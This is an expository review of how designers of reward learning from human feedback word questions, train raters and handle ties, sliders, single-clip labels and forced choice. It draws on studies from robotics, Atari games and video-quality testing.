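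Training raters is a practical option for a designer. Participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", and practised on three clips. They judged six pairs in their own way, saw a worked example of the rule, and judged six more with feedback. The researchers then told them how not to answer; the partial-return group, for instance, had to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later. After six more practice pairs, they judged 50 real ones. The researchers also changed the question to "which path has the highest score so far?" or its counterpart for the final score, so the wording may explain part of the effect.

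The third experiment tested whether this training carries over to a new task. Participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different rewards. The partial-return rule carried over well, but the regret rule had no measurable effect. Participants who had learned the regret rule found it harder to focus (2.4 against 1.2 on a 7-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves as less able to work out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already matched the regret account 73% of the time.

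The fourth experiment varied only the question. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked the other groups either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to target partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to target regret. They had chosen these by voting among themselves on a shortlist that also included "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" The question about immediate outcomes changed roughly one answer in ten, while the question about decision-making made no significant difference. The answers of people asked about immediate outcomes still depended on where the van ended up.

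The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. This randomness separates regret from a third account, the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus $V^*(s_L)$ minus $V^*(s_0)$. The change equals minus the regret when nothing is random, but otherwise it also rises when the agent is lucky. The question for this account was "Which path do you prefer to start with?". It didn't significantly move answers towards this account, but it unintentionally moved them towards regret, so a new wording may not have the effect a designer expects.

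Across the first four experiments, the control groups' answers matched regret more often than partial return, by between 7 and 15 percentage points, which agrees with the 2022 result. Steering people towards regret therefore mostly makes their usual answers more consistent, while steering them towards partial return goes against how they would otherwise answer.

The samples are small, and the significance tests make them look larger by treating every answer as a separate observation, although each person in the smaller experiments gave about 50 answers. The study of self-driving videos avoided this problem by averaging each participant's responses before testing. In the training experiment, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may differ in more than their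 training. In the rewording experiment, they excluded 33 of 60.

A designer's ultimate aim is a better reward function, and 8 of the 10 comparisons of learned reward functions favoured the influenced group. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test. In three of the eight, the raters' answers hadn't shifted significantly, so some of the improvement may be luck. The clearest failure was training towards partial return, where the learned rewards did worse than the control group's. The researchers think the data contained too few pairs in which one clip reached the goal early. Adding 50 artificial answers about such pairs improved the results for every group.

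### Whose question is it?

One objection is that this kind of training teaches raters to answer a question they don't care about. The experiments provide some evidence for this. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the regret group averaged 6.3 out of 7 and the partial-return group 4.2. Yet both groups followed their rule in about three quarters of their answers, which suggests that people in this game largely followed the rule even when they only partly agreed with it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow their instructions or their own values.

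The researchers reply that they aren't trying to change what people want, only how people turn it into an answer. They also considered whether the training had simply taught the scoring rules better. If so, one group's answers should have fitted best under both accounts, but no group's did.

The reply is fairly convincing when the rest of the system can predict the consequences that the rater has stopped considering. A rater who compares only what happened will choose the car speeding toward the wall. This does no harm if other clips show crashes and raters mark them down, because the reinforcement learning algorithm can learn that speeding toward a wall leads to a crash. If no clip shows a crash, the ratings could have reflected the danger only through the rater's foresight, which the instruction excludes.

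The experiments can't settle this question, because participants used a scoring table the researchers had taught them instead of their own values. Nobody tested whether people with their own ideas about driving would be happier with the resulting agent.

How much the objection matters also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for their judgements, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. A contractor who applies the designer's ranked list to a hopping robot is extending the designer's judgement, and has little reason to object that the list isn't their own. But if the designer consults people because their views are supposed to count, a tie-breaker they would reject defeats the purpose.

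There may be no neutral way to ask the question, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) asked 15 people to rate the harm of pairs of prompts that meant the same thing but used different words. Average ratings differed by 17.7 points out of 100, but there were only two such pairs, and the difference was significant for only one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. The design of a question therefore includes what raters are told about how their answers will be used.

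A designer can instead keep the question as it is and fit the answers with the regret model. This takes more computation, because the best achievable return has to be estimated again whenever the reward model changes. Using the partial-return formula on regret-based answers can also work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the result measures how good each action is compared with the best one, which can still train a capable agent. They also suggest collecting both kinds of answer. In the case of a lottery, comparing outcomes teaches the system that winning is better than losing, while comparing decisions teaches it that buying a ticket is a bad choice.

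If a designer imposes a rule, asking raters afterwards how often they agreed with it takes almost no effort. Low agreement would be a good reason to reconsider the rule.

### Questions about particular features

The questions so far ask for an overall verdict. A designer can also ask about one aspect of the behaviour, which researchers call a feature, such as the distance a car keeps from other traffic.

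In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu, Singhal and Dragan asked people to compare two clips of a simulated car and then name the feature most responsible for their preference. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, position in the lane and distance to other cars. In their model, the probability of naming a feature rises with its weight multiplied by how much the clips differ in that feature. If the clips differ by 3 units in distance to other cars (weight 1) and by 1 unit in speed (weight 2), the products are 3 and 2, so the rater is more likely to name distance, even though they care more about each unit of speed.

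Ten students answered 20 queries of each type. The researchers learned one reward function from the plain comparisons and another from the comparisons with a reason. In test scenes, participants chose the driving from the second reward function 74% of the time. A query with a reason takes more effort, so the advantage would probably be smaller if raters spent equal time on each type.

Asking for a reason may also make the comparison itself more reliable. In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated how strongly choices followed the true difference in reward. The coefficient was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a reason. At a reward difference of 0.5, raters would choose the better clip about 69% of the time without giving a reason and 94% of the time when giving one. But when the system was going to ask for a reason, it favoured pairs of clips that differed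 in only a few features, which are easier to compare anyway.

People can't always say why they prefer something, so the researchers also simulated raters who could skip the second question. For one reward function, the system assigned a probability of 0.8 to rewards close to the true one with skipping, up from 0.6 without it. When the system tried to predict skips and choose its queries accordingly, that probability fell to 0.23, which surprised the researchers.

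In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) reverse the order by naming the feature before the rater chooses. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people tend to neglect some features. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot identifies the neglected feature, picks pairs of movements that differ in it, and displays a message that says it is uncertain about that feature and asks the rater to focus on it.

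When the question changes, the formula used to fit the answers has to change too. Suppose movement A stays further from the person but tilts the cup, and the rater, who is concentrating on distance, chooses A. An ordinary fit would treat the choice as an overall preference, which would make tilting the cup appear acceptable. Merker and colleagues therefore multiply each feature's contribution by an attention factor, which they set to zero for every feature the rater wasn't asked to consider. The answer then affects only the weight of the feature the rater was asked about.

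Twelve people tried the system with and without these messages, and with and without a starting estimate that discards what the demonstrations implied about neglected features. They answered 10 queries for each of two tasks in each of the four conditions. Both additions significantly improved the learned reward, and they helped more together. The messages also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. But participants didn't feel that they could express themselves better, and their rankings of the conditions showed no significant preference. The researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot misidentifies them.

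In simulation, the messages helped much less. With one neglected feature, the learned reward improved quickly and then got worse with more answers, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. The simulated raters also paid full attention to everything without a message, so a message could only narrow their answers. Real people can't attend to everything at once, which probably explains why they benefited more. They also stopped after 10 queries per task, perhaps before the decline would have shown.

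Some participants noticed the missing balance. One wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest, and another liked doing the balancing. Merker and colleagues propose widening the instruction to cover more features as the robot learns, but they haven't yet tested when to widen it or whether changing the question partway through would make it harder to answer.

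## The answers the rater may give

A rater who understands the question may still have no preference between two clips, for at least four reasons. The designer can learn something different about the agent's behaviour from each.

### Four reasons for having no preference

The clips may be equal in value. In the pendulum task from the 2017 experiments, the agent has to keep a pendulum pointing up. If the pendulum just hangs down in both clips, neither is better.

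The difference between two clips may be too small to notice. One of the two fallen pendulums may be swinging slightly higher, and so be closer to recovering, but few people would spot this in a 1.5-second clip. This difference is below the rater's indifference threshold, which is the smallest difference in value at which the rater stops treating two clips as equal.

Each clip may be better in a different way. Suppose a car covers 40 metres in clip A but passes close to a cyclist, while in clip B it covers only 25 metres and leaves the cyclist plenty of room. A rater can see that A is faster and B is safer but may be unable to say which is better overall. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), who also use speed and safety as their example in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, call this incomparability and distinguish it from indifference.

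Finally, the rater may lack information. If one pendulum has fallen and the other is off screen, the rater can't tell whether the hidden one is upright or has also fallen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sorts missing preferences into three groups by whether the person could fill the gap. In the first, the person lacks knowledge or hasn't reflected enough, and there is one answer to discover. In the second, the person could settle the question in several ways, and nothing determines which. In the third, the person can't settle it at all, as perhaps when someone has to say whether the death of a friend would be worse than the deaths of two acquaintances. The hidden pendulum belongs in the first group, but the two cars could belong in any of the three. The second group is a problem for a designer, because a rater pressed for an answer may make up a preference on the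 spot and the opposite one next week.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a test that helps separate equality from conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem better either, so the original two careers weren't equal. In the 1950s, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce credited a version of this argument about preferences to Howard Raiffa.

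Applied to the two cars, the test needs three observations:

1. The rater has no preference between A and B.
2. The rater prefers A+, in which the car covers 42 metres and passes the cyclist at the same distance, to A.
3. The rater has no preference between A+ and B.

If A and B were equal in value, anything better than A would also be better than B, so the rater would have to prefer A+, the improved version of A, to B. With the two fallen pendulums, if one starts to swing visibly upwards, the rater will prefer that clip at once.

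However, a threshold of perception can produce the same three observations. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, meaning that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. The standard counterexample is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each ties with the next, but someone who likes unsweetened coffee will clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Similarly, if each version of an agent is very slightly worse than the one before, a rater who compares only neighbouring versions could answer "tie" every time while the agent becomes much worse.

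To see how a threshold affects the test, write $v$ for the value of a clip and suppose that a rater prefers A to B only if

$$v(A) - v(B) > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the indifference threshold. Let $\delta$ be 1, and let A, B and A+ have values of 10, 10.6 and 11.2. The rater prefers A+ to A, because the difference of 1.2 exceeds the threshold, but B is within 0.6 of both and ties with both. All three observations hold, although there is only one scale of value and no conflict. The test is still right that A and B aren't exactly equal, but the reason is that the rater can't see a difference of 0.6.

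Even that conclusion can be wrong if the threshold varies between pairs. Clips A and A+ show the same road and cyclist, so a rater may easily spot an extra 2 metres. If B shows a different road, the rater may miss the same 2 metres when comparing A+ with B. A and B could then be exactly equal and still produce all three observations.

A larger improvement helps to distinguish a threshold from a conflict. In the numerical example, the rater will choose any clip worth more than 11.6 over B. When speed conflicts with safety, the rater might still hesitate even if the car covers 60 metres and they can see the improvement.

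Philosophers disagree about what the test shows, even about careers. Some think the options have a definite ranking that we don't know. Others think it is indeterminate which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. For example, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. She argues that if Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, he is comparable with the slightly better one before, and so on back to Michelangelo.

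A designer can use the method without settling this debate. The designer slows down the safe car in steps until the rater clearly prefers the fast one, then speeds up the safe car until the rater clearly prefers it. The range of speeds between those two points shows roughly how the rater trades speed against safety, which is much more than a single answer of "equal" would show.

The table shows how the rater's answer is likely to respond to each change.

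| Reason for no preference | Improve one clip slightly | Improve it a lot | Show the rater more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in value | Preference appears if the improvement is visible | Preference appears | No change |
| Difference too small to notice | Often no change | Preference appears | Slow motion or a measurement may reveal a preference |
| Merits conflict | Often no change | Preference may appear | Usually no change |
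| Lack of information | Often no change | Preference may appear | Preference appears, or the clips turn out to be equal |

### "Tie" and "can't tell"

Christiano and colleagues gave their raters two buttons to use when they couldn't pick the better of two clips. The instructions told them to click "tie" if both clips "look about the same to you", and "can't tell" if they didn't understand what was going on or found it hard to evaluate. The system kept the ties, which train the reward model to predict similar total rewards for the two clips, and discarded the pairs marked "can't tell".

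Two fallen pendulums should get similar rewards, so a tie between them is worth keeping. If one pendulum has fallen and the other is off screen, storing a tie would teach the reward model to give them similar rewards, even though the hidden one may have been upright.

Discarding pairs has a drawback, though, because the discarded pairs aren't a random sample. If raters could never judge a clip in which the pendulum was out of sight, the reward model would get no training data on those situations, and its scores for them would be unreliable. The team's rule that a visible, upright pendulum beats a hidden one provides some of that data.

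The buttons fit other cases less well. The paper says a tie means the clips are "equally good", but the instructions told raters to judge whether they looked the same. A rater who sees a robot hop equally well in two very different styles might hesitate to click "tie". The two cars are even harder to classify, because they look different and the rater understands both clips. The closest answer is "hard to evaluate", but the system then discards the conflict. The instructions probably prevented most such cases by ranking the criteria.

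For the Atari games, the researchers also asked raters to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. If a clip began after the agent had died, leaving nothing to judge, raters could treat it as "purely average play". Such a clip loses to one in which the agent shoots an enemy, beats one in which an enemy shoots the agent, and ties with another clip of a dead agent.

The simulated rater used by Christiano and colleagues answered "equal" only when the two clips had exactly the same true reward, which was fairly common in games where points are rare. They note that such ties never made up a large majority of the data, and that ties are informative as long as they aren't too common. The simulated rater never needed a "can't tell" option because it could detect any difference in reward, had no conflicting aims and had all the information it needed. Its ties therefore represent only the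 first of the four states.

### What a single "equal" button hides

Many systems offer fewer answers. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, lets raters choose the left clip, the right clip or "equal". Under its instructions, raters should choose "equal" if both clips show similar performance, but they may also choose it when they can't decide, so an "equal" answer can mean any of the four states.

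*Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), which applies preference reasoning to a French admissions platform, describes indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of information, and points out that indifference constrains the final ranking more tightly. Suppose a rater prefers clip C, which shows an upright pendulum, to clip D, which shows a fallen one. The rater then compares C with clip A, in which the pendulum is off screen, can't decide, and clicks "equal". If A equals C, then A must also be better than D. Nothing the rater saw supports that conclusion, but the fitting procedure will raise the predicted reward for whatever was happening off screen.

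Other designers discourage raters from answering "equal". *Residual Reward Models* let volunteers press the space bar for "equal" but told them to try to avoid it. This produces more choices, but the data no longer show which pairs left the volunteers undecided.

When the rater must choose, close pairs and confusing pairs can look identical in the data. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In his model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the probability of choosing one item divided by that of choosing the other) are

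$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after careful thought, $\beta$ measures how much attention the rater gives this difference, and $\eta$ is a habit or bias, such as favouring the clip on the left. Without bias, a difference of 0.4 with full attention ($\beta = 1$) gives the better clip a 60% chance of being chosen, and so does a difference of 4 with a tenth of the attention ($\beta = 0.1$). The Bradley-Terry model therefore assigns both pairs the same small reward difference, although one clip is much better in the second pair.

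Xing proves that raters' choices alone can't separate reward, attention and bias, however many the designer collects. More labels can make up for low attention, but halving attention ($\beta$) roughly quadruples the number needed to tell which item is better. He suggests using other evidence, such as how long raters take to answer and where they look.

A "can't tell" button helps only when raters know they are missing something. In the arm-scratching task, a rater may sincerely click "tie" because the video shows no sign that one robot is pressing dangerously hard. Ties are therefore least trustworthy when raters can't see the important differences.

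Conflicts between aims are a better candidate for a separate button. Drago and colleagues argue that a rater who can't choose between speed and safety is behaving rationally, and that discarding the answer hides the conflict between the two aims in this pair. They propose four answers: first clip, second clip, indifferent and incomparable. Their system learns a separate reward function for each objective. With two objectives, ideal data would reveal both functions, but not the scale of the conflict or which objective to call speed and which safety. With three or more, many sets of objectives fit the same answers equally well.

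The work is mainly mathematical, with a small grid-world example, and it assumes that raters use the fourth answer only for real conflicts. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that missing information and ambiguous questions also make people unable to compare. A designer could separate real conflicts from these other causes by asking a short follow-up question whenever a rater declines to choose, such as "Is each clip better in some way, or couldn't you see enough?" Raters would have no extra work on the pairs they find easy.

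### How strongly the rater prefers a clip

Choices between two clips also don't show how much better the rater thought the winner was. A rater who barely prefers A gives the same answer as one who strongly prefers it. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tried to capture this with a slider that people move towards the robot movement they prefer. The ends mean a strong preference and the middle means none.

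Their model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height. Let $G$ be the largest reward difference between any two of the robot's possible movements. A person who makes no errors moves the slider to

$$\psi = \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\alpha\,G}$$

but no further than 1 or −1. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the person uses the ends of the slider. If $G$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.7, a reward difference of 7 or more pushes the slider all the way, and a difference of 2.1 moves it to 0.3.

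An error-free choice of A shows only that A has the higher reward, which rules out some sets of weights. A slider position of 0.3 also fixes the size of the difference relative to $\alpha G$, which rules out many more. The robot has to estimate $\alpha G$ along with the weights. To allow for human error, the model adds normally distributed noise to $\psi$ and rounds the result to the nearest permitted position. A step of 0.1 gives a slider with 21 positions, and a step of 1 gives three options: A, B and "about equal".

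The researchers simulated 284 people teaching a car whose reward had ten features. After 20 queries chosen to be as informative as possible, the similarity between the learned and true weights (1 is a perfect match) was just under 0.8 with three options and between 0.86 and 0.90 with the slider. The paper gives slightly different figures in two places. The slider improved driving much less, because cars taught with three options already earned 97% or 98% of the best possible reward, and the slider raised this to 100%.

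The comparison may favour the slider because of how the model rounds. With three options, the simulated person answers "about equal" whenever $\psi$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example above, that includes differences of up to 3.5 out of a possible 10, which is a very high threshold for indifference. Real people might well pick a side at smaller differences. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that the rounding affects when people answer "about equal", but argue that the comparison is fair because their three-option learner outperformed the one in earlier work on a simpler driving task.

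They then tested the slider with people who watched videos of a robot serving a drink. The movements differed in the drink served, the robot's speed, the height of its path, the orientation of a pan and whether the drink passed over or behind the pan. Participants first wrote down their preference for each of these, which probably made their answers more consistent than usual. They answered 10 queries in each format, and the researchers used the learned rewards to predict their answers to 10 new slider queries.

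| | Slider | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| 18 people, random queries: prediction score | −36.2 | −51.2 |
| 14 people, informative queries: prediction score | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| 18 people: ease of answering (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 people: ease of answering (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The prediction score is a log-likelihood, so higher is better, and the slider's advantage was highly significant in both studies. But none of the scores is impressive. A model that gave all 21 slider positions the same probability would score about −30, assuming natural logarithms. The rewards learned from three options did much worse than that, so they must have put high probability on the wrong positions. The high threshold may be partly responsible. If someone picks a side over a small difference, a model that predicts "about equal" for small differences will infer a large one and predict slider positions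 that are too extreme.

One objection is that slider answers are naturally better at predicting other slider answers. The researchers therefore tested predictions on a mix of three slider queries and three three-option queries from the first study, and the slider still did significantly better.

People found the three options easier than the slider in both studies. To the researchers' surprise, they didn't find the slider significantly more expressive. They were also about equally happy with the robot's final movement whichever format had trained it, though the task may have been too simple for better predictions to make a visible difference. Three options seem to be enough for a designer who only wants the robot to serve a drink acceptably. The case for a slider is stronger when the reward has to rank mediocre behaviours correctly as well as find the best one.

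Slider positions are also imprecise. In a pilot study with three people, the noise that best fitted their answers had a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the main simulations. With that much noise, someone who means to put the slider at 0.3 will land on the wrong side of the middle about 16% of the time. The researchers suspect that some of the estimated noise is really a poor fit between the model and how people use sliders.

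A coarser scale raises the same problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two text answers from a language model and rated one "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or rated the two "about the same". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had originally rated it much better, and 58.6% if they had rated it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested models only on the strong preferences. Strength ratings are useful here even if you don't trust their exact values, because they show which choices people are likely to repeat. But dropping slight preferences also removes the pairs that would test whether models can make fine distinctions.

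Neither format shows why a rater has no preference. The middle of a slider can still mean that the movements are equal, that they differ too little to notice, that each is better in some ways, or that the rater couldn't see enough.

### Judging one clip at a time

A designer can avoid ties between clips by asking raters to score one clip at a time. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes both formats, with ratings from 1 to 10 for single clips and a choice of better, worse or equal for pairs. It notes that many researchers use comparisons because they assume people find them easier. The experiment by White and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

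In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the simplest version, in which raters label each clip "good" or "bad". They want to serve many users with a few policies, so their system groups users whose labels suggest similar tastes and trains one policy per group. In their main tests, each of 30 users labelled 50 or 100 clips of a simulated robot.

All of these users were programs. Each scored a clip from 0 to 1 by weighting three features, which for the hopping robot were energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. A score above 0.5 meant "good", so the labels distinguish two clips only when their scores fall on opposite sides of that cut-off. Clips scoring 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels, while clips scoring 0.51 and 0.95 get the same one. In a direct comparison, a rater would probably call the first two equal and prefer the 0.95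 clip in the second pair.

Real users wouldn't all place the cut-off at 0.5, either. Two people with identical tastes but different standards would disagree about every clip between their cut-offs, and the system might put them in different groups. Standards also affect the learned reward, because in this method a clip that is as likely to be good as bad gets an average reward of zero. A strict user who labels nearly everything "bad" will produce mostly negative rewards. If falling over ends the run, the agent may then learn to fall quickly to avoid further negative rewards.

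A rater who sees only one clip can still face conflicts and missing information. Calling the fast car that passes close to a cyclist good or bad is no easier than comparing it with the slow one. This difficulty didn't arise for the programs, because their fixed weights turned every conflict into a number. They could also measure energy efficiency directly, which a person watching a video can't do. Kim and colleagues reversed some of the labels to imitate human mistakes, 16% in one test and 28% in another, but left trials with real people to future work. Those trials would benefit from a "can't tell" button, since a forced label of "bad" for a clip the user couldn't judge would count against behaviour that may have been fine.

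## Forced choice compared with a tie option in human experiments

Researchers in other fields have argued for well over a century about whether to let people decline to choose between two things. In the 19th century, Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), accepted undecided answers and counted each as half a vote for each side. The practice fell out of use about a hundred years later, when signal detection theory arrived. This theory assumes that an observer can always act on the difference between two noisy impressions, however small.

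Human experiments still differ in whether they let people answer that two options are equal. In *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026), viewers compared videos on two displays and could press only a left or right key. *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment* (2026) drew on 250,000 answers from nearly 10,000 people, who could also choose "equal quality". For taste tests, the standards organisation ASTM allows either format, but under forced choice the taster must pick a sample, even at random. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) gave listeners a "no preference" option, contrary to the international standard ISO 5495, and notes that researchers still debate the effects of offering one.

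### Do guesses carry information?

One argument for forced choice is that people who feel they are guessing may be right more often than chance. A rater might insist that two hopping robots look the same but, when forced to choose, pick the one that hops slightly higher 55 times in 100. If the rater answers "equal" instead, that information is lost. The counterargument is that guesses also vary at random, which can easily hide a weak signal.

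Suppose a designer compares a new version of an agent with the old one, using 100 pairs that each contain one clip from each version. The new version is slightly better, but the rater sees no difference in any pair. Under forced choice, the rater guesses every time. With a tie button, the rater answers "tie" every time, and the designer counts each tie as half a vote for each version.

| | Guesses right 50% of the time | Guesses right 55% of the time |
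|---|---|---|
| Votes for the new version, forced choice | 50, give or take 5 | 55, give or take 5 |
| Votes for the new version, tie button | exactly 50 | exactly 50 |
| Typical error, forced choice | 5 votes | 5 votes |
| Typical error, tie button | none | 5 votes |

Error here means the distance from the result that an unlimited number of guesses would give. If guesses are right half the time, they are pure noise, and the tie button is better however many pairs the designer collects. At 55%, the two formats do equally well. Forced choice gets the right answer on average but has a 13% chance of giving most of the 100 votes to the worse version. The tie button's result is always 5 votes too low.

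More pairs help only forced choice, because its error shrinks as the guesses accumulate, while the error from ties stays the same. If guesses are right with probability $p$, forced choice becomes the more accurate format once the number of guesses exceeds

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

This is about 2,500 guesses when $p$ is 51%, about 100 when it is 55%, and about 10 when it is 65%. So the argument depends on how accurate people's guesses are and how many of them are about the same small difference.

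### A test with and without "not sure"

Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, tested both formats on 254 crowdworkers. They were interested in image quality, but they asked workers which of two patterns had more black dots. They used dots instead of compressed photographs because the number of dots gives a definite right answer, whereas people sometimes prefer a slightly compressed picture to the original.

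One pattern in each pair had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Participants judged 40 such pairs in each format, in random order. They saw each pair for five seconds and had three more seconds to answer. Each format also included 10 trap questions, in which one pattern had about 450 dots. The researchers dropped 19 people who failed at least three traps or skipped at least five questions, which left 235. In the analysis, they counted each "not sure" answer as half right and half wrong.

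| | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6,695 | 6,092 |
| "Not sure" answers | – | 931 |
| Wrong answers | 2,637 | 2,309 |
| Mental demand (median, 0 to 100) | 77.5 | 75 |
| Overall workload (median, 0 to 100) | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Misfit of the fitted curve (deviance) | 37.0 | 23.3 |
| Rank correlation between accuracy and number of dots | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Threshold (extra dots needed for 75% accuracy) | 25.2 | 27.1 |
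| Width of the threshold's 95% interval | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The researchers fitted a smooth curve that predicts accuracy from the number of extra dots, and it fit considerably better when participants had a "not sure" button. The forced-choice data departed from the curve by more than chance would explain. With the button, accuracy also rose more regularly as the pairs got easier. Some of this improvement is automatic, because half-votes don't vary randomly the way guesses do.

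The evidence on workload is weaker. Mental demand was significantly lower with the button, but only by 2.5 points out of 100, and the other five parts of the questionnaire showed no significant difference. With six parts, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would show a significant difference at the usual threshold by luck.

The threshold moved by about two dots, a significant change. Forced choice produced 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones than the format with a "not sure" option. If the 931 "not sure" answers account for the whole difference, people's guesses on those pairs would have been right about 65% of the time. Counting them as half right therefore lowers measured accuracy from 71.7% to 70.3%, and the fitted curve reaches 75% only with more dots. The 65% figure is rough because it comes from subtracting one noisy total from another, and the data are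 compatible with anything from just over 50% to the high 70s. For the five hardest comparisons, the same calculation gives 61%, which could well be chance.

Simulations support the same conclusion. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes 10,000 simulated experiments in which observers answered "no preference" whenever a difference fell below a threshold. Splitting those answers evenly narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimated differences too small. Jenadeleh and colleagues favour the "not sure" button based on their results, but they do not determine which of the two thresholds is closer to the truth.

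This shrinkage of reward differences affects mainly the small ones, where people most often answer "not sure", so the reward model may not learn to reward slight improvements that add up over a long run. A uniform shrinkage would hardly matter for an agent.

### Effort and fatigue

Another argument for forced choice is that a bored rater can press a tie button for every pair without watching. Rahul, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026) call this "spamming" in *Transforming Video Subjective Testing with Training, Engagement, and Real-Time Feedback*. At Amazon Prime Video, where they work, people compare differently compressed versions of the same film clip and answer that the first is better, the second is better, or both look similar.

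The researchers tried to discourage misuse of the button without removing it. They divided 80 people into three groups, and each group judged 60 pairs on high-quality televisions. One group started without preparation. Another first watched a one-minute video about compression flaws and then took a quiz on pairs with a clear difference in quality, with an explanation after each answer. The last group took the quiz and, during the main test, also saw a live attention score that rose or fell with their answers to pairs with a known winner. Three people failed the quiz.

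| Preparation | People kept | Average attention score | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 145 | 25% |
| Quiz | 25 | 224 | 8% |
| Quiz and live score | 27 | 246 | 3% |

The quiz cut the tie rate by two thirds and greatly improved the attention score, so the trained group evidently learned to see differences that the others had missed. However, the quiz also taught people to avoid the "similar" button. A right answer earned 1 point, a tie 0.25 and a wrong answer nothing, and participants needed an average above 0.6 to pass. Someone who couldn't see the difference would average 0.5 by guessing but only 0.25 by pressing "similar". The live score lowered the tie rate again, from 8% to 3%, but didn't significantly improve the attention score, so this second drop looks more like reluctance to answer "similar" than a better ability to see differences.

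Training also changed what people counted as better. Ordinary viewers often prefer a slightly compressed version of a grainy film because it has less grain, but the introductory video presented loss of grain as a flaw. After training, the ratings followed the compression level more closely. This makes them more useful to an engineer testing compression, but less useful to a designer who wants to know what viewers like.

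Forced choice doesn't prevent low effort either. A bored rater can press "left" every time, and those answers do more damage than ties because they look like real preferences. Including some pairs with an obvious winner will expose careless raters in both formats.

Some researchers argue that forced choice is tiring when raters see no difference. Jenadeleh and colleagues quote the organisers of an earlier image-compression test, who offered a third answer because it "reduces subject stress and fatigue" but gave no evidence. The small difference in mental demand in the dot experiment gives this argument some support. Raters in the robot-drinks experiment found three options easier than a slider, but this supports the argument only loosely because the study didn't include forced choice.

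Forced choice can also be quicker. *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) tested it against three other methods, including a slider that people could leave at zero if they saw no difference. With only two versions of each picture to compare, most observers could make 170 forced choices in half an hour but only 130 slider judgements. Forced choice also separated good pictures from bad ones most clearly, though its lead over the slider wasn't statistically significant. A plain tie button would probably take less time than the slider, which also asks for the size of the difference.

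A tie option does, however, require the rater to judge whether a difference is big enough to count before saying which way it goes. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that people disagree about where a tie begins. The study measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. When the researchers merged "tie" with either of the other answers, agreement was about 0.25, much the same as with all three. When they merged the two preferences, leaving only "tie" and "not a tie", it fell to 0.07. The study rated forced judgements as higher in quality overall, but still considered tie answers from crowdworkers usable with caution.

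### Simple data and hidden habits

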